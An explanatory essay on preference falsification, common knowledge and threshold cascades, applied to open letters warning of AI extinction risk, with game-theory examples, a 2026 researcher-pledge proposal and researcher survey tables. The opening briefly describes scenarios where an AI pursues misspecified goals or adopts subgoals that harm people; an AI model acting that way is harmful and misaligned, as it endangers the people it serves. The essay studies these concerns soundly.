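# Preference falsification, common knowledge and open letters on AI extinction risk

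## The claim that a public statement can end a shared silence

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI), on May 30, 2023, with the signatures of several hundred researchers, executives and public figures. The signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They worry that a sufficiently capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with human values. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who signed, had described several ways this could happen. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarized them, including a badly specified goal and a subgoal that an AI adopts to finish its task but that does too much harm to people.

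The organizers put a preamble above the sentence, more than twice as long as the sentence itself. They wrote there that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that they hoped a succinct text would overcome this obstacle. They also wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. Common knowledge is a technical term from philosophy and game theory, and its use here implies a theory of how an open letter works. The theory has four steps:

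1. Many people who work on AI, or who make policy about it, privately think that it could cause a catastrophe as grave as extinction.
2. They hide this, because they expect others to mock or sideline anyone who admits it.
3. A public statement with enough well-known names shows all of them, at the same moment, how many others share the worry.
4. Speaking then costs less, and officials can voice policies that they would earlier have avoided as absurd.

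Dan Hendrycks, the organization's executive director, called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private, the *New York Times* reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He said that even people in the AI community wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster. Hendrycks organized the letter and had an interest in this reading of it. But at least one signatory's conduct fits his description. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that same month to speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

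### Hiding a view and misjudging a group

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for the behavior in the second step, saying in public something other than what one privately thinks because of expected social or professional penalties. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran gave the example of a gay person who stays in the closet. Another of Kuran's examples, closer to AI research, is an intellectual who does not voice approval of a theory because doing so seems likely to bring ridicule. Econlib quotes the formal definition from Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, a public preference is what the person conveys to others, and falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Silence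 is a borderline case. A researcher who never mentions extinction has not lied, but if colleagues take the silence for lack of concern, it affects them in much the same way as a false statement would.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the concept about a century ago, as *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts. EBSCO's *Pluralistic ignorance* gives the example of a confused student who sees that nobody else looks confused, assumes that the rest of the class has understood, and does not ask a question. If most of the class is confused and reasons the same way, nobody asks.

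The student's assumption about the rest of the class is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Such beliefs can be far off. Americans underestimate popular support for climate policies by nearly half, according to *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study of eleven countries, found that people in seven of them underestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused (by about 12 percentage points in Brazil), but people in the other four overestimated it (by about 17 points in China). Anyone who expects a letter to embolden worried researchers is therefore assuming that those researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues share their worry. If they overestimate it, accurate information would discourage them.

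Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can reinforce each other. People who hide a view make it seem rarer than it is, which gives others who hold it more reason to hide it too. But either can exist alone. The students in the classroom face no punishment beyond embarrassment. Under a dictatorship, people may know that their neighbors also hate the ruler but still praise him, because the police will arrest anyone who stops. Whether an open letter on AI can end a shared silence therefore depends on what penalty people fear. Mockery from colleagues should fade once many of them turn out to agree, but an employer may still be able to dismiss a critic however many people sign.

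### Why common knowledge differs from everyone knowing

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with another classroom example. Every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows, so the fact is only mutual knowledge. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

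Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes shows why the difference matters for behavior. The psychologist Steven Pinker uses it as the leading example in *From Game Theory to Gossip*, a summary of a 2025 book on common knowledge. Every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but one who laughs may laugh alone, since the others may admire the clothes or be ready to pretend they do. When a small boy blurts out that the emperor is naked, everyone within earshot learns that everyone else has heard it too, and the crowd's deference turns to scorn.

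If a courtier had instead whispered to each onlooker separately that most of the others saw a naked man, he would have ended the pluralistic ignorance, because each onlooker would then hold a correct second-order belief. But no one would know whether the others had heard the same whisper, so laughing would still be risky. An opinion survey that a researcher reads alone resembles the whisper. A letter on the front pages is closer to the boy's shout because it is a public signal, a message that everyone receives and that everyone knows the others receive.

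A public signal can contain very little. Pinker retells a Soviet joke about a man who hands out leaflets in a Moscow train station. The KGB arrest him, find that the leaflets are blank, and demand an explanation. He replies, "What's there to write? It's so obvious." The 2023 statement also contained little, and DW pointed out that it didn't describe particular dangers or remedies. The omission was deliberate. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message", and the short text was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the specifics.

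People still disagree about whether a statement with so little detail is worth signing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), again with the stated aim of creating common knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recorded the argument that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take some form of global control. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they care about a problem and then design specific plans. Ball's objection is a serious one against a policy proposal, but it has less force against a statement meant to let people find out who agrees with them.

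The comparison with the emperor fails in one respect, because anyone in the crowd could check the boy's remark by looking, but nobody can check the probability of human extinction that way. A letter can make it common knowledge that certain people are worried, but this doesn't establish whether they are right. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, conflated the two when he said, in ABC News' *Tech world warns of risk of extinction from AI*, that the statement showed it to be common knowledge "that the threats from AI are real". The organizers were more careful in their preamble, which referred only to the number of people concerned.

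Real people never quite have common knowledge in the strict sense. Pinker concedes that people get confused after three or four layers of "I know that she knows", and suggests that they rely on a simpler intuition that something is out in the open. Philosophers have developed weaker concepts, such as approximate common knowledge, which would apply to a letter that most members of a profession have heard of and assume the rest have heard of too.

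### From speaking out to policy

Even when people have good information about others' views, somebody has to speak first. Kuran illustrated this difficulty to Mounk with a repressive regime, where the first critic does not know whether there will be a second, and the second does not know whether there will be a third. People also differ in courage. Each has a speaking threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will. If the thresholds happen to be close enough together, the result is a cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. A joint letter shortens the early, most dangerous part of this sequence because hundreds of names appear on the same day. The organizers of the 2023 statement still needed people willing to sign when few others had. They first showed it to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and it reached employees of the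 large AI companies only afterwards.

The last step of the claim concerns the Overton window, the range of policy positions that officials can voice without others treating them as unserious. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a policy institute in Michigan, who developed the idea in the mid-1990s. The institute uses Prohibition as an example: a federal ban on alcohol was law in the United States a few generations ago, but virtually no politician would propose one today.

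The Mackinac Center's account of how the range moves is hard to reconcile with the hopes people place in open letters. On this account, politicians are mostly followers. They can occasionally shift the range through a brave endorsement, but it usually moves as social values slowly change, and no letter could change those in a day. The two ideas are compatible only if values have already shifted without officials noticing, in which case a letter would update their estimates of those values.

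Mounk offered a possible example of such a delayed and then sudden change. For much of the COVID-19 pandemic, mainstream American publications dismissed the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Then *New York* magazine ran a long article on the evidence, three or four other publications quickly published similar ones, and within weeks the theory was respectable. Mounk interprets this as a cascade among journalists who had not wanted to be the first to look like a crank. But evidence for the theory had also been accumulating, so some of them may simply have changed their minds.

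### Three accounts of what a letter does

Every letter about AI has the same ambiguity. Organizers favor an account that can be called revelation, in which a letter shows people what others already thought. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 post, provides a small piece of testimony for this account. Someone who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, found that public endorsements of a book about the danger were "slightly breaking" their model of where the Overton window lay. The endorsers' names surprised the drafter, who presumably already knew the arguments.

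Research on misperception gives this account qualified support. Bursztyn and Yang (2021), in *Misperceptions about Others*, found that false beliefs about other people are widespread and that experimenters can generally correct them. The corrections sometimes also change behavior, though often only immediately afterwards. Defenders of the account therefore need to explain why a letter's effect would last longer. One possible reason is that a signature, unlike a corrected belief, stays in public view and is hard to take back.

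A rival account is that a letter persuades people who were not already worried. Short texts may be able to do this. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, subjects read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. The article made 52% of them at least moderately more worried about an AI catastrophe, and support for federal rules on AI rose by a similar degree among 56%. Unlike that article, the 2023 statement did not explain the danger, so if it persuaded anyone, it probably did so through the standing of the people who signed it.

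Critics of the AI industry have proposed a third account, that the letters are publicity. On the day the statement was published, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suspected hype. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and treats talk of extinction as a way to draw attention away from the proven harms of existing products. Such critics could point to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who signed the statement and called for regulation. He had also threatened to pull the company out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI rules, then partly backed down. The account fits the academic signatories less well, since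 many of them had no product to promote.

The accounts differ in what an observer should find after a letter appears:

| Account | Private concern | Beliefs about others' concern | Public speech and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Stays the same | Rises toward the true level | People who had kept quiet speak up, and officials voice bolder policies |
| Persuasion | Rises, including among people who had nothing to hide | Rises as others change their minds | Speech follows the change of mind |
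| Publicity | Stays the same | Stays the same, because readers discount the signatures | Companies gain attention and influence over rules, and their conduct does not change |

Counting the people who speak out cannot by itself show whether a statement revealed private opinions or changed them, because either should lead more people to speak. Distinguishing the two requires measuring private opinion before and after the statement. Officials' language is an equally poor test of the publicity account, because a company could sign for commercial reasons and still widen the range of acceptable policy. AlgorithmWatch itself acknowledges that policy documents from before the letters never mentioned societal collapse, and that by September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the words of an open letter. Signatures can also overstate concern. Kuran told Mounk that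 a movement in Turkey rose to power on religious preferences people had long hidden, then became repressive itself. Such a movement can make others hide their views, and in a profession where people are expected to sign, some signatures may also be falsified preferences.

Public statements could also discourage coordination. According to *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, leaders of the companies that build the most capable models insist that coordination to slow down could never happen, and if enough prominent people publicly repeat that a treaty is impossible, hopelessness could become common knowledge even among governments that would privately have liked to try. Economic officials have long feared that such statements can be self-fulfilling. Pinker recalls that when President Jimmy Carter told his adviser Alfred Kahn never to say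 "depression", Kahn warned instead of "the worst banana in 45 years".

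## Models of hidden opinion and common knowledge

Two kinds of formal model support the idea that a letter can end a shared silence. Threshold models assume that speaking out has personal downsides, which shrink as more people speak. Common-knowledge models describe what people must know about one another before they will act together. The two kinds overlap, but they lead to different advice on how to design a letter, and a letter can fail in either.

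### The cost of speaking and the cost of lying

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, directing the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire.

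Kuran's explanation starts from a choice that every citizen faces, between siding publicly with the government and siding publicly with the opposition. One consideration is reputation. Supporters of a cause reward one another with company, protection and a sense of importance, so a position becomes more attractive as more people publicly take it. The other is integrity, because people dislike saying what they do not believe. Kuran told Mounk that this cost varies from person to person but is always there. A citizen sides with the opposition when

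F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people whom the citizen expects to support the opposition in public, and x is the citizen's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). F and f are the reputational rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's side, respectively, and N is the value of staying true to oneself. A higher S or x raises the left side and lowers the right. Each person therefore has a speaking threshold, the level of expected support at which switching to the opposition becomes worthwhile, and this threshold is lower for people who privately favor the opposition more strongly. In AI research, a professional norm that talk of extinction is unserious takes the place of the government.

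The inequality leaves out any benefit from changing the regime. Kuran assumes that one person's influence on the outcome is negligible, so people consider only how speaking affects them personally. That fits an engineer who adds the four-hundredth name to a letter better than it fits Hinton, whose signature made headlines. Kuran does let some people count for more than others, such as a lieutenant stationed in the capital compared with a peasant in a remote region. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, which left out integrity, everyone joins whichever side benefits them more. Kuran objected that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

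The model can have several equilibria, where actual support for the opposition matches the support people expect. In one of Kuran's diagrams these are at 0, 50 and 80 percent, and the middle one is a tipping point. If an event persuades everyone that 40 percent of the population will side with the opposition, fewer than 40 percent find it worthwhile to do so, people lower their estimates, and support falls back to zero. If they expect 60 percent instead, support climbs to 80. In another diagram, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, so the tipping point is only 20 percent, and once expected support passes it, support grows until everyone has joined. In a third, zero is the only equilibrium, so no announcement can produce lasting support.

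A letter on AI risk mainly changes S, the support that people expect. It can set off a cascade only if private worry is already common enough, and the penalties for voicing it light enough, for the letter to push S past the tipping point. A letter that fell short would be discussed briefly before people went silent again. Private worry alone is not enough either. In one of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as the scale allows, but nobody says so publicly.

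Kuran gives revolutionary leaders three tasks: publicizing hidden discontent, creating more of it, and making it more rewarding to join. The revelation account of open letters describes only the first, and the second is persuasion. Khomeini did both, and the organizers of a letter can too.

Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* adds that, over time, hiding opinions can leave fewer of them to reveal. According to Living Economics' summary, *Private Truths and Public Lies*, ideas that are "unthinkable" in public may eventually become "unthought", because people who never hear an argument have little reason to come up with it themselves. If a field avoided the subject of extinction for long enough, its newer members might have no hidden worry, and a letter would have to persuade them from scratch.

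### Ten researchers

The idea of a threshold is older than Kuran's model. Kuran, who applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), referred readers to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling for clear accounts of how bandwagons work. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window but nobody follows. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals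 and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

If ten AI researchers all privately worry about extinction and their thresholds for speaking are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, each one who speaks prompts the next, and all ten end up speaking. If the thresholds are instead 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, only the first speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

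Suppose an organizer offers the second group a letter that will appear only if at least three of them sign. The researcher with threshold 0 is willing to sign, and so are the two with threshold 2, because each would appear beside two others. Once the letter appears with three names, the researcher with threshold 3 speaks too, and the rest follow one at a time. In general, a letter with a minimum of *k* names can appear if at least *k* people have thresholds of *k* − 1 or less. Such a letter can bring out people who would stay silent if everyone had to speak one at a time.

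| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Average threshold | Speakers without a letter | Speakers if a letter needing three names is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5.4 | 1 | 1 (only two will sign) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |

In the group with thresholds 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, no minimum would help, because there would always be one willing signer too few. The group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 adapts an example from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Its members are by far the readiest to speak on average, but without a letter they all wait for somebody else to begin. A survey that reported only the average level of concern in a profession would therefore be little help in predicting whether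 its members were about to speak out.

Granovetter found the same sensitivity in a model of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At each step, the share of people who have joined equals the share whose thresholds were at or below the previous level of participation. Raising the standard deviation of the thresholds from 12 to 12.5 increases the final number of participants from about four to nearly all 100. No realistic poll of researchers could distinguish between those two populations.

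Macy and Evtushenko found that real groups may be less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. They replaced his exact thresholds with probabilities, so that simulated people occasionally joined too early or held back too long. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, much of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone who joined early could fill a gap between thresholds. Early joiners could even start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first. The effect was stronger in larger groups, which suggests that one missing person matters much less in a profession of thousands than among ten colleagues.

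Even so, cascades are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kuran argues that once hidden grievances have come into the open, a writer can use them to support almost any theory of why the revolution had to happen. Participants also revise their own histories, since after a revolution it is prudent to claim that one lost faith in the old regime early. A researcher who says after a popular letter that he had been worried for years may have a similar motive. Kuran's theory is also hard to test. It predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, so each surprise seems to confirm it, while a quiet society is compatible with either widespread hidden discontent or none.

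### What a public letter adds to private knowledge

In the ten-person example everyone can see how many others have spoken, but members of a real profession mostly see the colleagues around them. Macy and Evtushenko point out that a cascade can stall because the next person in line has no connection to those who have already acted. Granovetter noted a related problem with villagers who adopt birth control but keep it to themselves. Their neighbors might be ready to follow but do not know that anyone has started. A prominent letter shows the whole profession, at the same time, how many people have spoken.

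The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of why this matters in *Convention* (1969). People drive on the right because they expect others to do so, and because they expect the others to expect it of them. Lewis argued that such conventions rest on common knowledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann defined the concept mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence and adjusts. AI experts disagree in public about the probability of extinction, so they evidently do not satisfy Aumann's conditions. But his reasoning complicates the revelation account, since learning that a respected colleague is worried may be a good reason to worry more.

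Michael Chwe applied common knowledge to public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Chwe interprets ceremonies, parades and televised events as ways of letting each member of an audience see that others are watching too. One example is Apple's advertisement introducing the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh worked with few other computers, so it was a poor purchase unless many people bought it, and each viewer knew that millions of other potential buyers were watching. Chwe also found that sellers of goods whose appeal depends on other buyers were willing to pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programs.

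A small game shows how this applies to speaking out. Two researchers, Ana and Ben, are both worried about AI. If both say so publicly, each gains *b*. If only one does, that person loses *c*, and staying silent yields nothing. Ana does not know what Ben will do, but puts the chance that he speaks at *p*. Her expected payoff from speaking is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

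When the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, Ana needs to be more than 75 percent sure that Ben will speak too. If she could lose her job by speaking alone, and she rates that loss at 9, she needs to be more than 90 percent sure. The same arithmetic applies to a government that wants to propose a treaty but is afraid of doing so alone.

Kuran's integrity cost can be added to this game. Suppose staying silent causes Ana discomfort *d*. She then speaks if *p* > (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the confidence she needs falls from 75 to 50 percent. If *d* is greater than 3, she speaks whatever Ben does, so she is the person with threshold 0.

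Now suppose that an organizer emails Ana privately to tell her that Ben is worried, and sends Ben the same news about Ana. Neither knows about the other's email. Ana is now certain that Ben is worried, but as far as she can tell, he still believes that she is unconcerned and expects to stand alone if he speaks. She might put the chance that he will speak at 20 percent, which makes her expected payoff from speaking 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2. Ben reasons the same way, so both stay silent, although each knows that the other is worried. Private emails to a thousand researchers could fail for the same reason.

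The emails are weak mainly because recipients know too little about one another, rather than because of the medium. If each message credibly stated that all thousand researchers had received it, it would have much of the effect of an open letter. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that common knowledge can often be replaced by a weaker condition, in which everyone thinks a fact sufficiently likely, thinks it sufficiently likely that the others do, and so on. If Ana and Ben would both speak after reading such a message, and each sees a 90 percent chance that the other has read it, both will speak because 90 percent exceeds the 75 percent threshold.

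Larger groups can be harder or easier to coordinate, depending on how many people must speak for speaking to be safe. If ten researchers are safe only when all ten speak, and each has a 90 percent chance of reading a message, the chance that the other nine have all read it is about 39 percent. If any 500 out of a thousand are enough, a few unread messages hardly matter. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people distinguish between private and common knowledge when they have to coordinate.

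People may stay silent even when their worry is common knowledge. Ana and Ben could each know that both are worried, know that the other knows it, and so on without end, and still expect each other to keep quiet. Each would then put *p* at zero and be right to stay silent. Speaking together and staying silent together are both stable outcomes of the game, and people need some reason to expect the first. A signed letter provides one, because a signature is already a public act. An opinion poll on the same front page would show that many researchers are worried, but not that any of them will say so.

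Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, also covers the opposite case, in which people try to keep something from becoming common knowledge. A veiled bribe or sexual innuendo lets the listener guess what the speaker means without it being said openly, so both can carry on as before if the offer is unwelcome. An AI researcher who tells a manager that it might be worth "thinking about the long-term picture" is doing something similar. The manager may understand perfectly well, but a workplace could be full of such hints without anyone feeling able to rely on them. On Pinker's account, a blunt public statement creates common knowledge that even many hints do not.

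### Mistaken signals coordinate people too

A public signal coordinates people's actions whether or not it is accurate. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with financial markets and central banks in mind. In their model, each person wants to choose an action that suits the true state of the world and is close to what others choose. Each has private evidence and sees one public announcement. Because the announcement is both evidence about the world and a guide to what everyone else will do, people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

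The size of the distortion depends on how much people care about matching one another, which Morris and Shin denote by *r*, a number between 0 and 1. If the announcement has precision *α* and private evidence has precision *β*, people give the announcement a weight of *α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)). Someone who cared only about the truth would give it *α* / (*α* + *β*). When the two sources are equally precise, that weight is one half, but it rises to two thirds when *r* is 0.5 and five sixths when *r* is 0.8. Everyone in the model is rational, and each person gives the announcement extra weight because the others do.

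By the same reasoning, a letter that overstated the danger of AI could sway researchers who had good private grounds for doubting it, and a confident public dismissal could silence those who had good grounds for worry. However, Lars Svensson, a monetary economist, replied to Morris and Shin in 2006 that making an announcement more precise lowers welfare in their model only under unusual conditions. Private evidence must be more than eight times as precise as the announcement, even at the value of *r* that most favors Morris and Shin's conclusion. AI researchers' private evidence about extinction may not be that much more precise than a statement by leading experts, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI.

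### How the design of a letter changes the calculation

Anonymity removes the reputational penalty in Kuran's inequality, so people can state their private preference safely. But an anonymous total reveals little about who will speak publicly. A researcher who learns that 60 percent of colleagues are secretly worried still has to guess how many would say so under their own names, and would face the same penalty as before for speaking alone. Readers also cannot check unnamed signatures or weigh the standing of the signatories.

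Releasing all the signatures at once also helps, because signers can compare their threshold with the length of the finished list instead of the number of people who have already spoken. Organizers still have to decide whether to show prospective signers who has signed so far. Showing the list reassures hesitant people, but it also means that later signatures partly reflect earlier ones, which makes the final count weaker evidence of what the signers independently believe.

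The choice of early signers also matters. *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* models protest and shows that a citizen who is too willing to revolt can reduce others' incentive to revolt. One plausible reason is that this citizen's participation reveals little about whether revolt is worthwhile. If the same holds for letters, a famous skeptic who has become worried is a more useful early signer than someone who has warned of catastrophe for twenty years.

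Minimal wording lowers the integrity cost, which in Kuran's model rises with the distance between what people say and what they believe. A short sentence is close to the views of many people who would disagree about a longer one, but less becomes common knowledge. Two officials who have both read a one-sentence warning know that they share a concern, but if one prefers licensing and the other a moratorium, neither knows which proposal the other would support. They then face a new coordination problem over policy.

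A conditional pledge changes the payoffs more radically, because nobody has to act unless enough others have made the same pledge. The clearest AI example is a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Employees of frontier AI companies would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and agree to do only safety research. The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open, and a survey would first find out whether any version was acceptable. The proposal was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

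Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would publish the names only if the condition was met. Until then it would show running totals for each company, with the companies' names disguised. In the game between Ana and Ben, this secrecy almost eliminates the penalty for being alone. If a failed pledge leaks with probability *q*, signing is worthwhile when *p* > *qc* / (*b* + *qc*). With the earlier values of *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, and a 5 percent risk of a leak, a researcher needs to think success is about 13 percent likely, compared with 75 percent for speaking openly. The calculation depends heavily on trust in the website, and the proposal admits to having no way to verify a work email address without some risk of alerting the employer.

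A low threshold for signing would not be enough to bring about a pause, because every company must reach its quota and the least willing workforce could prevent it. The proposal names seven developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching its quota, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 21 percent. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33 percent, but could make Western employees less willing to sign, since they might fear that their competitors would catch up. One commenter estimated that the less trusted developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need at least the staff of Elon Musk's xAI to take part.

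Conditional pledges are good at removing the fear of acting alone, but someone who joins a successful walkout may still lose income or a job, and foreign employees on some American visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. For such a person *b* may be negative, and then no guarantee about other people makes signing worthwhile. Employees also have a reason to leave the walkout to others. One who favors a pause gets most of its benefit whether or not he walks out, and his signature matters only if the count would otherwise fall exactly one short. Kuran's model avoids this problem by assuming that people ignore their effect on the outcome, but a scheme meant to stop work still faces it.

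The running totals could help or backfire. According to the proposal, even an untriggered pledge would be useful, because it would show how many employees were ready to make a sacrifice, and a poor response would undercut the argument that the industry can regulate itself. In a threshold model, though, worried employees who see a low number on a public website also learn that few colleagues are prepared to act. If that number is below the tipping point, they could become more reluctant than they were when they had to guess. The right to withdraw a pledge adds further uncertainty, since people may sign while the condition looks remote and withdraw as it comes near. Speaking under one's own name is a much smaller step than joining a walkout. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that some OpenAI researchers did so in July 2026 after signing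 a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

### Cascades that look alike from outside

All of these calculations use thresholds that nobody observes. Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and that they depend on the situation, so the same person may have one threshold for signing a letter and another for resigning. A researcher can infer thresholds afterwards from the order in which people spoke, but this is circular unless the inferred thresholds also predict what happens in another case.

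Granovetter described one attempt to do that, by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 of the villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The method did far better than ordinary statistical prediction when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the fact, which makes the method look better than it would in a real forecast. There are only a handful of large open letters on AI, too few comparable cases to apply the same method.

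A sudden run of public statements may also occur because people are reacting separately to the same event. Granovetter borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain. Many AI researchers who spoke out in the spring of 2023 had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some would probably have spoken without any letter. A threshold model does not explain a run of statements if most people would have acted regardless of how many others had.

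Imitation is harder to rule out. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herding that he illustrated with two restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine of them have also had a private tip in favor of B, but the one whose tip favors A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out his own tip, so he goes to A as well. Everyone else follows, and B stays empty although nearly all the tips favor it.

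*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how often people who learn from one another's actions settle on the wrong choice. In its basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behavior. Each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and can see what earlier people did but not why. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even when her own signal is unfavorable, because their choices suggest two favorable signals, which outweigh hers. Her decision then reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. When *p* is 0.7, the paper's formula implies that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice in about a quarter of cases. A group of a thousand is therefore only slightly more reliable than one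 person acting alone, although pooling their signals would almost always give the right answer.

This process and Kuran's would look the same in news reports: a few respected researchers announce that AI could kill everyone, and hundreds more soon join them. If the hundreds had been hiding their opinions, each name adds evidence that informed people are worried, but if they inferred the danger from the first few signatures, their names add little information. A letter can involve both processes, and the same person may sign partly out of long-held conviction and partly out of respect for Hinton.

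The two processes respond differently to new information. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that conformity enforced by punishment tends to grow more rigid the longer it lasts. An informational cascade is fragile because everyone in it knows that it may rest on very little evidence, so a modest piece of public evidence can reverse it. If researchers' professed concern about extinction collapsed after one reassuring result, that would suggest that many had been copying one another. Concern that they had already reported in confidential surveys, before any prominent colleague spoke, would be better evidence that they held the view privately and were staying quiet until others spoke.

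## Surveys of what AI researchers and officials privately believe

In the summer of 2022, two teams confidentially surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risks. This was months before the release of ChatGPT and before the two best-known letters of 2023, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Many researchers were already concerned. It is harder to tell whether they were hiding their concern, because few surveys measure what respondents say in public or what they think their colleagues believe.

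### Estimates from before the letters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared the three surveys. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

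In the two later waves, each respondent also received one of several more direct questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered any future AI advances, and another covered only cases where humans had failed to control advanced AI. A third, added in 2023, covered the next 100 years.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
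|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment, by version | – | 5%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 5% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

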